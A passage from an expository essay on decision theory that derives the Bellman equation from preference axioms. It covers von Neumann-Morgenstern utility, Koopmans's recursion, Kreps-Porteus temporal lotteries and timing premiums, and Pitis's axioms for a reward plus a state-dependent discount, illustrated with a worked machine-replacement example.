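# Deriving the Bellman Equation from Preference Axioms

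## What does it mean to derive a Bellman equation from preferences?

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a decision as its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. Researchers in economics, operations research and reinforcement learning usually derive it by assuming that an agent wants the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, then rearranging that sum. Deriving it from preferences means starting instead with someone who can compare uncertain futures, and looking for the conditions on those comparisons under which a Bellman equation describes them.

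### The equation and where it usually comes from

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An MDP also has a reward R(s, a) for each step and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, that shrinks later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend only on the current state, in which case it is called stationary, or on the whole history, and it may choose at random.

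Write V(s, π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π:

V(s, π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Every term after the first contains a factor γ. Take that factor out, and what remains inside the bracket is the same kind of sum, started one step later from the next state. For a policy that picks action a in state s, this gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

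V(s, π) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′, π)]

where the expectation runs over the next state s′. The term V(s′, π) is the continuation value. If the policy randomises, one averages the right-hand side over its actions. For the best attainable value V⋆ the equation has the same shape with a maximum in front:

V⋆(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ E[V⋆(s′)] }

Pitis (2019) notes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that the MDP Bellman studied in 1957 arose from an equipment replacement problem. A toy version of such a problem illustrates the equation. A machine is either good or worn. A good machine earns 10 per period and has a 3/4 chance of still being good in the next period; otherwise it becomes worn. The owner of a worn machine can keep running it, which earns 2 and leaves it worn, or replace it, which costs 2, earns nothing in that period and guarantees a good machine in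 the next. The discount factor is 0.8.

Suppose the owner never replaces the machine. A worn machine then earns 2 forever, so its value solves V = 2 + 0.8V, which gives V = 10. The value of a good machine solves V = 10 + 0.8(¾V + ¼ × 10), which gives V = 30. If the owner always replaces a worn machine, solving the two equations together gives 40 for a good machine and 30 for a worn one. These values also satisfy the equation with the maximum. Running a worn machine for one more period and then replacing it brings 2 + 0.8 × 30 = 26, less than the 30 from replacing it now. The values from never replacing do not satisfy that equation, because replacing a worn machine once and never again brings −2 + 0.8 × 30 = 22, more than the 10 from never replacing it.

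All of this assumes that payoffs add up over time, that one factor discounts them at every step, and that the owner deals with risk by averaging. Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept these assumptions as a general account of goals. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is the claim that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to make this claim precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). Pitis points out that researchers adopted the framework for practical reasons, and that nobody had shown it was suitable for general use. Economists had been deriving discounted sums from axioms since Tjalling Koopmans's work of 1960, but mostly for outcomes without risk. Pitis knew of no study, including his own, that directly justified the MDP from axioms as a model of rationality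 in general.

### Preferences first, utility second

Decision theorists can take utility and probability as basic and work out what a person should prefer, or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also allows, they can take preferences as basic and derive utility from them. Representation theorems take the second approach. Such a theorem consists of a list of axioms about a preference relation and a proof that, whenever the axioms hold, some numerical function ranks the options exactly as the person does. The function describes the person's preferences, but the person need not have the numbers in mind when choosing. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) therefore aptly call it an encoding in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*.

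The theorem behind most derivations of the Bellman equation is the one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) published in 1947. It concerns lotteries, meaning outcomes with known probabilities. A mixture pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery that yields L with probability p and M otherwise. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being equally happy with an apple and a banana counts as a judgement. Having no view at all on how two things compare violates the axiom.
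- Transitivity: someone who finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, finds L at least as good as N.
- Independence: the person finds L at least as good as M if and only if they find pL + (1 − p)N at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then for some p the person is indifferent between M and the mixture pL + (1 − p)N.

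(Pitis writes completeness and transitivity in an equivalent form that uses strict preference.)

Critics have resisted independence more than any other axiom. Bowling and colleagues explain it with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas has to prefer the apple coin, whatever that chance is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend this by imagining that the toss has already happened but nobody has looked. If it came up tails, the choice of coin makes no difference, and if it came up heads, the person wants the apple. The argument is persuasive, but plenty of intelligible ways of choosing violate its conclusion. For example, a cautious person might prefer apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, and judge every lottery by its worst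 possible outcome. That outcome is chocolate for both coins, so this person is indifferent between them despite preferring apples to bananas.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. They also proved that any other function whose expectation represents the same preferences has the form cu + d, with c positive.

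Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do their squares, 9, 4 and 1. Both scales work equally well as long as the person chooses only among sure things, because only the order matters. This is called ordinal utility. Now suppose the person must choose between a sure banana and a fair coin toss that gives either an apple or chocolate. On the first scale, the toss has an average value of 2, the same as the banana. On the squared scale, the toss averages 5 and the banana is worth only 4. The ranking alone doesn't determine the choice, which is why Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who discuss the same situation with abstract outcomes, move to preferences over lotteries.

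Now suppose the person compares lotteries and finds a sure banana exactly as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate. If the apple is set at 1 and chocolate at 0, the banana must be 0.7, the lottery's average. A scale of 30, 24 and 10 works equally well, because it is the old scale times 20 plus 10. Squaring the old scale no longer works, because it puts the banana at 0.49 while the lottery still averages 0.7, even though the person regards them as equally good. On every admissible scale, the step from chocolate to banana is 7/3 as large as the step from banana to apple. Utility of this kind is cardinal, meaning that it is fixed except for its zero point and its unit.

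Statements about such ratios are statements of preference. Bowling and colleagues express the claim that A beats B by α times as much as C beats D without mentioning utility. The claim means that the person is indifferent between two mixtures, one that gives A with probability 1/(1 + α) and otherwise D, and one that gives B with the same probability and otherwise C. If A and D are both banana, B is chocolate, C is apple and α = 7/3, this reduces to the 70–30 indifference above.

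Cardinality, however, depends on valuing a lottery at the average of its parts. Cubing the expected utility of every lottery gives a function that still ranks all lotteries correctly but no longer values them this way. The uniqueness in the theorem therefore holds among functions that represent preferences through their expectations. Quiggin (2002) explains in *Expected utility* that von Neumann and Morgenstern revived cardinal utility to analyze uncertainty, and that taking the mean of utilities requires a cardinal measure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that its cardinality had any normative significance.

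### What "assuming expected utility" can mean

A derivation of the Bellman equation that "assumes expected utility" may be assuming any of three different things, and conflating them causes much confusion about what such derivations achieve.

A derivation may assume reward maximisation, meaning that the agent ranks policies by their expected discounted sum of rewards. This is the strongest of the assumptions. The Bellman equation follows from it by the rearrangement above, so a derivation that started here would add nothing to that rearrangement. Pitis proves that such preferences satisfy both the VNM axioms and the axioms he adds for choice over time.

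A weaker assumption is that the VNM axioms hold for lotteries over whole futures. The axioms then give each future a single utility but don't determine how that utility relates to the steps along the way. The machine's owner might mind a second breakdown much more than a first, or care only about how things end. Bowling and colleagues show that the four axioms supply little structure. One can always define the reward of a step as the change in utility from adding that step to the history so far, and then rewards trivially sum to utility. But the reward in an MDP depends only on the present state and action, whereas this reward generally depends on the complete history, and a bounded agent may be unable to compute it.

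Anyone who applies the VNM axioms to futures has to decide what a future is. Bowling and colleagues use histories, which are records of what was observed and done. Pitis uses prospects, which are pairs of a starting state and a policy, with all the uncertainty still unresolved. The later *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) restricts the axioms to lotteries over prospects with deterministic policies, so that independence applies to the environment's randomness but not to the agent's own random choices. Pitis rightly calls this the paper's central modelling choice, because two theorists can both accept the VNM axioms and still disagree about the value of the same randomised policy.

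The VNM framework also includes the reduction of compound lotteries. A fair toss that gives access to a second fair toss for an apple is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of an apple. The time between the tosses does not affect the final probabilities, so it does not affect the value.

The weakest of the assumptions drops that reduction and imposes independence separately at each date. Suppose a coin toss determines a payment due next year, and the recipient can hear the result today or only when the payment arrives. The payment and the odds are the same either way, yet many people would care when they hear. Early news about income can help with planning, but Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish that advantage from a purely psychological preference for early or late resolution. The model of David Kreps and Evan Porteus is designed to allow for this psychological preference. In it, people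 choose among temporal lotteries, which record both what uncertainty yields and when it resolves. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) describes the resulting criterion as a generalisation of VNM utility over the vector of rewards.

Independence then applies only to risks that resolve at the same date. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren observe in *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility* that this is weaker than ordinary independence to the extent that the person cares about timing. It still yields a recursion, in which the value of receiving z now and then continuing is u(z, E[U]). Here U is utility from the next date on, and the function u, called the aggregator, increases in its second argument. The person averages over risks within a date, but the aggregator can be nonlinear in that average, unlike in the usual Bellman equation.

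Pitis does not assume reward maximisation, but he keeps the VNM axioms over whole futures. By adding a few conditions on how plans fit together over time, he derives a generalised Bellman relation in which the discount may vary with state and action. Kreps and Porteus keep independence only at each date. Other models give up independence altogether, as the cautious person with the two coins does, and some of these capture risk aversion in ways that expected utility cannot.

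### Why linear, and why the same multiplier?

The owner of the worn machine in the earlier example is about to replace it and is considering three plans for afterwards, which are to never replace again, to replace once more and then never again, or to replace every time. With a good machine to start from, these plans are worth 30, 36 and 40. Before the replacement, their values under the Bellman equation are −2 plus 0.8 times those amounts, which is 22, 26.8 and 30.

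A sensible owner should rank the three plans in the same order before the replacement as after it. This requirement, called dynamic consistency, is modest and does not by itself imply these numbers. Values of 22, 24 and 30 would preserve the order just as well. With those values, however, the 6 extra units of continuation value that separate the first two plans would add only 2 units today, while the 4 units that separate the last two would add 6. A unit of continuation value would be worth 1/3 of a unit today in the first comparison and 3/2 in the second, whereas in the Bellman equation it is always worth 0.8. Dynamic consistency requires only that a plan's value increase with its continuation value, and an increasing relation can have any amount of curvature. Something more is needed to explain why the continuation value should enter linearly, with a multiplier that does not depend on the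 plan that follows.

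## How did Kreps and Porteus derive a recursion from preferences over timing?

Economists derived a recursion with an unrestricted curve from a theory of futures that contain no risk, well before anyone connected that curve with attitudes to uncertainty.

### Koopmans's recursion for sure streams

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied utility functions for consumption programmes that run forever. His postulates include continuity, sensitivity (some change in present consumption makes a difference) and stationarity. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* writes S(C₁, ₂C) for the utility of consuming C₁ now and the stream ₂C from the next period on, and gives stationarity as the condition

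S(C₁, ₂C) ≥ S(C₁, ₂C′) if and only if S(₂C) ≥ S(₂C′)

Delaying two streams by one period, and putting the same consumption in front of both, leaves their ranking unchanged.

The recursion follows quickly. If two streams have the same utility, stationarity makes them equally good when C₁ comes before them. The utility of the whole programme therefore depends on the later stream only through that stream's own utility, and some function W satisfies

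S(C₁, ₂C) = W(C₁, S(₂C))

W increases in its second argument because improving the continuation improves the whole programme. Koopmans also assumed that the ranking of present consumption does not depend on what comes later, so a single number can represent present consumption. From these postulates he deduced impatience, a preference for earlier satisfaction, at least for broad classes of programmes.

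Koopmans's utility is ordinal, so the curvature of W carries no information about the person's preferences. Suppose W(c, v) = c + 0.8v, which gives the usual discounted sum. If we replace every utility by its exponential, the ranking of all streams stays the same, and the aggregator becomes W(c, v) = eᶜv^0.8. The first aggregator is linear in v and the second is concave, but both describe the same choices. To give the curvature meaning, we need to know the person's preferences over lotteries.

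### Lotteries that record when they resolve

In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978), Kreps and Porteus assumed a finite number of dates and built the objects of choice backwards from the last one. At the last date, T, only one payoff remains, so the objects are ordinary lotteries over that payoff. At T − 1, they are lotteries over pairs (z, d), where z is the payoff at that date and d is one of the lotteries available at T. At T − 2, they are lotteries over pairs of a payoff and a T − 1 object, and so on back to the present.

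Because of this nesting, a temporal lottery records when the person learns what they will receive. Suppose someone receives nothing today, and a fair coin toss determines whether they receive a small or a large payment tomorrow. If the toss takes place today, the temporal lottery is a half-half lottery over two pairs, (0, small) and (0, large). If the toss takes place tomorrow, it is the single pair (0, half-half lottery over small and large), held with certainty. Chew and Epstein (1989) draw temporal lotteries as probability trees. The tree for this example forks at its root if the toss is today, and after a single branch if the toss is tomorrow.

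Someone who reduces compound lotteries is indifferent between these two trees, because each payment has a probability of one half in both. Kreps and Porteus allow a person to be indifferent or to prefer one tree to the other.

### The axioms and the proof

Kreps and Porteus impose the VNM axioms on the lotteries of each date separately, so independence applies only to mixtures that resolve at that date. A further axiom, temporal consistency, links the dates by requiring that (z, d) be at least as good as (z, d′) at date t if and only if d is at least as good as d′ at date t + 1, once the person has received z. This resembles Koopmans's stationarity, but it relates today's preference relation to tomorrow's, and the two may differ. Kreps and Porteus also allow preferences at a date to depend on the payoffs received so far. Leaving out that dependence makes the proof easier to follow and changes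 nothing essential.

The proof starts at the last date. Preferences there satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so the person has a utility function for the final payoff and ranks lotteries over that payoff by expected utility. V(d) denotes the expected utility of the lottery d.

At T − 1, the VNM axioms also hold for lotteries over pairs (z, d), so there is a function U(z, d) whose expectation ranks these lotteries. Nothing yet connects U to V, because the theorem treats each pair as an outcome with no internal structure.

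At T − 1 the person ranks the pairs (z, d) by U, and at T they rank the lotteries d by V. Temporal consistency makes these rankings agree when z is held fixed. If V(d) = V(d′), the person is indifferent between d and d′ at T, and therefore between (z, d) and (z, d′) at T − 1, so U(z, d) = U(z, d′). U therefore depends on d only through V(d), and one can define W(z, v) as the value of U(z, d) for any d with V(d) = v. W is strictly increasing in v because a higher V(d) makes the pair better.

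The same argument then applies at T − 2, with the expected value of U at T − 1 in the place of V, and at every earlier date. The result is

U_t(z, d) = W_t(z, E_d[U_{t+1}])

where the expectation runs over the outcomes of the lottery d. In the other direction, anyone who evaluates temporal lotteries by such a formula, with every W_t continuous and strictly increasing in its second argument, satisfies all the axioms. The axioms and the formula are therefore two descriptions of the same class of people.

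Although the proof uses independence at every date, W need not be linear. Consider three outcomes available today, (z, d), (z, d′) and (z, m), where m is the half-half mixture of d and d′ that resolves tomorrow. Suppose the person prefers d′ to d. By independence tomorrow, m ranks between d and d′, and by temporal consistency the same ordering holds today, so U(z, m) lies between U(z, d) and U(z, d′). The axioms don't determine where in that interval it lies. Today's independence axiom concerns lotteries that resolve today and have these three pairs as prizes. In those lotteries (z, m) is a separate prize, so the axiom doesn't restrict how its utility relates to the utilities of (z, d) and (z, d′). Placing U(z, m) exactly halfway would require a further assumption, that the person is indifferent between a mixture resolved tomorrow and the same mixture resolved today.

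In Kreps and Porteus's theory, the curvature of W reflects the person's preferences, whereas in Koopmans's it depended on the chosen utility scale. Kreps and Porteus's utilities at each date are cardinal, so rescaling them can stretch or shift the graph of W but cannot straighten a curve or reverse its bend.

### What the curvature means

Suppose a fair coin decides between continuation utilities of 1 and 9, and the present payoff z is the same either way. If the coin is tossed today, the person averages W(z, 1) and W(z, 9). If it is tossed tomorrow, the person first averages the continuation utilities, which gives 5, and then applies W. To choose between the two dates, the person compares ½W(z, 1) + ½W(z, 9) with W(z, 5).

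| Aggregator, for the given payoff z | Value if the toss is today | Value if the toss is tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| √v | (1 + 3)/2 = 2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| v² | (1 + 81)/2 = 41 | 5² = 25 |
| 0.8v | (0.8 + 7.2)/2 = 4 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |

The person with the square root prefers to wait, the person with the square prefers to know today, and the person with the straight line does not care. Values in different rows are on different scales and cannot be compared, but we can measure the strength of each person's preference in continuation utility. For the person with the square, the early toss is as good as a late lottery with an expected continuation utility of √41, about 6.4, instead of 5. For the person with the square root, it is only as good as a late lottery with an expected continuation utility of 4.

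The general result follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. If W is convex in continuation utility, meaning that it bends upwards, the person weakly prefers early resolution of every such risk. If W is concave, the inequality reverses and the person weakly prefers late resolution. Conversely, a person who weakly prefers early resolution of every two-outcome lottery must have a convex W, because that preference is the inequality that defines convexity. W may also be convex over low continuation utilities and concave over high ones, or convex after one present payoff and concave after another. A person with such a W wants early news about only some risks.

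Koopmans's two aggregators can now represent different preferences. Suppose one person averages discounted sums at every date and another averages the exponentials of those sums. They rank all sure streams the same way but differ over when they want uncertainty resolved. The first has the aggregator c + 0.8v and is indifferent to timing. The second has the aggregator eᶜv^0.8 and prefers to find out late because it is concave in v.

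Timing indifference requires both inequalities at once. For every payoff z, every pair of continuation utilities v and v′, and every probability p,

W(z, pv + (1 − p)v′) = pW(z, v) + (1 − p)W(z, v′)

Only a function whose graph is a straight line in v satisfies this, so W(z, v) = R(z) + Γ(z)v for some numbers R(z) and Γ(z), with Γ(z) positive. Pitis derives a generalised Bellman relation of this form for MDPs. Dynamic consistency alone allowed a unit of continuation value to be worth 1/3 today to the machine's owner in one comparison and 3/2 in another. If the owner also has VNM preferences at each date, this is possible only if they care when they learn what will happen.

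Indifference to timing removes the curvature, but the slope Γ(z) can still vary with the payoff z.

### Decisions along the way

Kreps and Porteus also let the person choose among lotteries at each date. They replace the lottery d in a pair with a set of lotteries from which the person will pick one. They value a set at its best member, so the recursion applies W to the present payoff and the largest available expected continuation utility. In 1979 they extended these preferences to strategies in sequential decision problems with a finite horizon.

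The corresponding equation for an MDP appears in the work of Iwamoto, in *A Priori and a Posteriori Conditional Decision Processes with Nonadditively Recursive Utility*. In the notation used for the Bellman equation, it is

V_t(s) = max over a of W_t(s, a, E[V_{t+1}(s′)])

Backward induction requires only that W increase in its last argument, the expected continuation value, and not that rewards be additive. Raising the continuation value never lowers today's value, so the agent can first find the best plan from tomorrow onwards in each state, and then choose today's action.

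The recursion depends on when the agent takes the expectation. An agent could instead apply all the aggregators along each complete path, then take a single expectation over paths. Iwamoto shows that the recursion for this agent is generally defined over whole histories of states and actions, because the best action now can depend on what happened earlier.

Suppose an agent judges a path by the square root of its total reward. In the last period it can take a sure reward of 4 or a fair coin toss that pays 0 or 10. If it has earned nothing so far, the sure reward gives √4 = 2 and the toss gives an average of about 1.58, so it takes the sure reward. If it has already earned 16, the sure reward gives √20, about 4.47, and the toss gives the average of √16 and √26, about 4.55, so it takes the toss. Its choice depends on its past reward, even though that reward doesn't affect the options now available.

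The Kreps-Porteus version of this agent has the aggregator √(z + v²), which gives the same square root of the total when nothing is uncertain. In the last period, the agent compares 2 with 1.58 and takes the sure reward whatever it earned before, so it can decide from the current state alone.

The same example shows the timing effect, since √(z + v²) is convex in v. After a reward of 16, the gamble is worth about 4.55 to the agent that averages over complete paths, as if the toss were resolved at the start. With the expectation inside the aggregator, it is worth √(16 + 1.58²), or about 4.30. Iwamoto proves the general inequality for any finite number of stages and any fixed policy that depends only on the current state. With convex aggregators, a single expectation over complete paths gives at least as high a value as expectations taken inside the aggregator at each stage. With concave aggregators,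 the order reverses. The two calculations agree when each stage adds its reward to what follows or multiplies what follows by a nonnegative reward, because the aggregator is then linear in continuation utility.

### What early resolution would be worth

Whether W is curved for real people is an empirical question, but economists mostly used a curved W for other reasons. In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed a widely used special case of the Kreps-Porteus recursion that lets a modeller choose risk aversion separately from the willingness to shift consumption between dates. Financial economists used it to explain puzzles such as the high average return on shares. They checked that their values for the two parameters were reasonable, but not what those values implied about preferences over timing.

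Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, worked out the implication. They ask the reader to imagine facing a lifetime of uncertain consumption that reveals itself month by month, and then being offered the chance to have all of the uncertainty resolved next month. The consumption itself does not change, and the person can't use the information to adjust it. The price is a fixed fraction of consumption now and in every later month. The largest fraction the person would accept is the timing premium, which equals 1 − U₀/U₀\*, where U₀ is the utility of gradual resolution and U₀\* that of resolution next month. (The authors scale utility so that cutting all consumption by a tenth cuts utility by a tenth.)

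Two parameters determine whether this premium is positive. One is relative risk aversion (RRA), which measures dislike of gambles over proportions of one's wealth. The other is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which is high for people who readily move consumption from one date to another. In this class of preferences, a person always prefers early resolution exactly when RRA exceeds 1/EIS. Standard discounted expected utility forces RRA to equal 1/EIS, so the timing of resolution never matters under it.

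The premium depends heavily on how consumption changes over time. In the long-run risk model of Bansal and Yaron, the expected growth rate of consumption drifts slowly, so a small shock today affects growth for years. Other models treat growth in each period as independent of the past, or add rare economic disasters. Epstein and colleagues calculated the following premiums.

| Consumption process | RRA | EIS | Timing premium |
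|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 23% or 29% |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 24% or 31% |
| Independent growth | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 6.8% or 9.5% |
| Rare disasters, independent over time | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, persistent risk | 3 | 1 | 42% |

When EIS equals 1 and volatility is constant, the premium has a closed form:

π\* = 1 − exp[ (1 − RRA)/2 × β²σ²/(1 − β²) × (1 + φ²β²/(1 − βa)²) ]

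Here β is the monthly discount factor, σ is the volatility of consumption growth, and φ and a are the size and persistence of shocks to the expected growth rate. With Bansal and Yaron's parameters and an RRA of 10, the formula gives 27%. Setting only φ to zero, which removes the slow drift in expected growth, reduces this to about 7%. Most of the premium therefore comes from news about the distant future, the part of the consumption process hardest to verify. Epstein and colleagues note that a model with consumption growth that is independent over time fits US data well, and that statistical tests can hardly distinguish it from the long-run risk process.

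They find the large premiums implausible, because a quarter of lifetime consumption seems to them far too much to give up to learn sooner what one cannot act on. They admit that this is a subjective judgement and invite readers to consult their own intuitions. Lowering the EIS towards 1/RRA would shrink the premium, but in the Bansal-Yaron model an EIS below 1 makes the risk-free interest rate too high or too volatile.

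One of Epstein and colleagues' supporting calculations overstates the role of timing. The person in the long-run risk model would give up between 38% and 57% of consumption, depending on the parameters, to eliminate the risk altogether. Epstein and colleagues attribute between two thirds and three quarters of this amount to late resolution. They divide the factor by which early resolution raises utility by the factor by which removing all risk raises it. But that ratio would be between 0.43 and 0.62 even if early resolution brought no gain. Logarithms give a better division, because the logarithms of the gains from early resolution and from removing the remaining risk add up to the logarithm of the total gain. On that measure, late resolution accounts for 40% to 48% of the total, which is still a lot given that early resolution leaves the risk's outcomes and probabilities unchanged.

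### What people choose, and why

These premiums come from models, and there is little direct evidence of how strong the preference is. When Epstein and colleagues wrote, they knew of no experiment or market data that measured its strength. The few experiments they cite, including work by Ahlbrecht and Weber in 1996 and by Brown and Kim, test whether people prefer early or late resolution, not how much they would pay for it. Even a clear result on direction would be hard to apply to the macroeconomic models, because experimenters can offer only modest stakes and short delays, while the models concern a lifetime of consumption.

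Field studies of medical testing find that many people choose not to learn their results for various diseases, which suggests that some people prefer to know later or never. Since a result can improve decisions, Epstein and colleagues infer that the psychological benefit of knowing must be negative for these people. The inference is reasonable, but they doubt that it extends from health to consumption. Such refusals would be hard to reconcile with a convex aggregator for all risks, so they are evidence against a universal preference for early resolution, though not for a universal preference for late resolution.

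Anxiety is an obvious reason to want news early, but it fits the Kreps-Porteus model less well than it seems. If waiting is unpleasant, a person should demand more compensation for a lottery that resolves in a year than for the same lottery resolving tomorrow. They might then turn down the lottery a year ahead and accept it on the eve of the draw, although only the length of the wait has changed. Epstein and colleagues, who credit the argument to earlier work, point out that this is a form of dynamic inconsistency, which recursive utility rules out. Readers who imagine their own anxiety in the thought experiment will therefore name a higher premium than the model can justify.

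People most often want information early for the more practical reason that they can use it to plan. Spence and Zeckhauser (1972) gave an early treatment of this in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*. Kreps and Porteus suggested that a preference for early resolution might reflect a planning problem that the model leaves out.

In the replacement problem, for example, a good machine is worth 40 under the best policy and a worn one 30. If an inspector reveals today whether a good machine will wear out, the owner's value becomes 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 42 after good news and 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 after bad news. Good news has a probability of 3/4, so the average is still 40 and the owner would pay nothing for the inspection.

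Suppose that, today only, the owner can buy a service for 3 that guarantees a good machine next period. Without the inspection, buying it brings 10 − 3 + 0.8 × 40 = 39, which is less than the 40 from not buying it, so the owner declines. With the inspection, the owner buys the service only after bad news and gets 39 instead of 34. The average rises from 40 to 41.25, so the inspection is worth up to 1.25.

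Consider an economist who observes the owner but doesn't know about the service. If v is the expected continuation value without it, the owner's behaviour fits the aggregator

W(v) = max{10 + 0.8v, 39}

This function is flat for low v and then rises, so it is convex. The economist would conclude that the owner prefers early resolution for its own sake, although the owner maximises an ordinary discounted sum and values the inspection only because it can change a decision. The same happens with any hidden choice of this kind, because each option gives a straight line in v, the owner takes the highest, and the maximum of straight lines is convex. Hidden planning can therefore explain a preference for early news but never a preference for late news, since a planner can always ignore what they hear.

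Epstein and colleagues accept this account in theory, but want a concrete explanation before they believe it could produce a premium as large as 25% or 30%. Their thought experiment concerns consumption after all planning is done, and Chew and Epstein also think it unclear that anyone should want uncertainty about consumption itself resolved early. Kubler and colleagues contrast the Kreps-Porteus model with another 1978 model, by Selden and Stux, which assumes indifference to timing.

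The planning reply suggests that someone writing down an MDP can include the service among the actions and the inspector's report in the state. The value of 1.25 then appears in the maximum over actions, and the aggregator W can remain linear. W needs to be nonlinear only for people who would care when news arrives even if it could not affect anything they do.

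## Which axioms yield a reward plus a discounted continuation value?

Kreps and Porteus took the payoff at each date as given and asked how people combine it with what follows. Pitis starts with less. His decision process has states, actions and transition probabilities, but no rewards and no discount factor. It runs forever, and one can model a task that ends by adding a final state that repeats. From seven axioms about the agent's preferences he derives both a reward R(s, a) and a discount Γ(s, a), which combine with the continuation value in a straight line:

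U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

Here aΠ means taking action a now and following policy Π from the next step on. The numbers R and Γ may depend on the state and action but not on Π.

### What the agent ranks

Strict preference has to be asymmetric, so an agent can't prefer each of two futures to the other. Pitis argues that preferences over trajectories or policies, two familiar ways of describing a future, don't meet this requirement without further assumptions.

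A trajectory is a complete record of states and actions, so all the chance events in it have already happened. Suppose the owner of the machine in the replacement problem runs it for ten periods and it stays good throughout. The record is the same whether the owner would have replaced a worn machine or kept running it. Someone judging only what happened can ignore that difference, but someone judging how well the owner decided needs to know it. The same person could therefore rank two trajectories either way, depending on whether they are judging what happened or the owner's decisions.

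This is a good reason to state explicitly what a comparison of trajectories means, but it doesn't rule trajectories out. A theorist can stipulate that only what happened counts. Bowling and colleagues build their axioms on records of what happened, as do Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh.

Ranking policies alone is a problem because the ranking depends on the agent's starting state. Suppose the owner can also replace a good machine, on the same terms as a worn one, and compares two policies that differ only in the first period.

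| Policy | Value from a good machine | Value from a worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| Run the machine now, then follow the best policy | 40 | 26 |
| Replace the machine now, then follow the best policy | 30 | 30 |

The owner prefers running the machine if it starts out good and replacing it if it starts out worn, so neither policy is better from every starting state. Pitis shows this with a process that has two disconnected parts, where one policy does better in one part and worse in the other.

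Pitis therefore takes prospects as the objects of preference. A prospect (s, Π) stands for the whole random process that follows when the agent starts in state s and uses policy Π. Since none of this uncertainty has resolved yet, he compares prospects to the temporal lotteries of Kreps and Porteus.

### When the past matters

Prospects leave out how the agent reached the starting state. If two histories end in the same state but lead the agent to rank policies differently, preferences over prospects are still not well defined. Pitis rules this out by assuming Markov preference in addition to his seven axioms, which means that preferences over prospects don't depend on the time or the history so far.

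He defends the assumption in several ways. One can restrict the theory to the first step, when there is no history. The usual objectives for MDPs already satisfy the assumption. It also describes many artificial agents, such as the DQN agent of Mnih and colleagues, which learned to play video games and chooses each action from its current input alone.

None of this helps when an agent's preferences really do depend on the past, and such preferences can arise from quite ordinary objectives. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums. Playing forever is worth 1 and working forever is worth 3, but the best plan is to play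 today and work from tomorrow, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2.

There is only one state in this problem, so under Markov preference the agent has the same preferences every day. Each day it wants to play just once more, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of these three plans. To carry out its original plan, an agent must weight play by 0.5 and work by 0.9 on the second day, instead of weighting both by 1. With these weights, working forever is worth 2.70 and one more day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent chooses to work. Its preferences are consistent over time, but they depend on how many days have passed.

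Pitis's general remedy is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. He first considers historical prospects, which pair a complete history y with a policy. Two histories y and y′ belong together if they end in the same state and if, for all policies Π and Ω,

(y, Π) ≻ (y, Ω) if and only if (y′, Π) ≻ (y′, Ω)

where ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". The groups of histories become the states of a new, internal process. If the machine's owner minds a second breakdown more than the first, and all later ones as much as the second, the internal state has to record whether there has already been a breakdown. For the agent that works and plays, every day has its own group, so a single state becomes infinitely many. Pitis notes that there may even be uncountably many groups when the original process has finitely many states. Markov preference is therefore a weak demand on preferences if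 one is willing to enlarge the state, but the enlarged process may be far too big to be useful.

The grouping also guarantees less than Pitis claims. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) uses a similar construction for finite-horizon problems, but adds two conditions. Histories in the same group must stay equivalent after any common next step, and the agent must be indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both.

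The condition on the next step ensures that the current group, the action and the next state together determine the next group. Pitis doesn't state this condition, but it follows if his other axioms hold for historical prospects. If two plans differ only in what the agent does after a particular next state z, and z has positive probability, then an agent that averages over next states and is dynamically consistent ranks the plans now as it will once z arrives. So two histories that give the same rankings now also give the same rankings after z.

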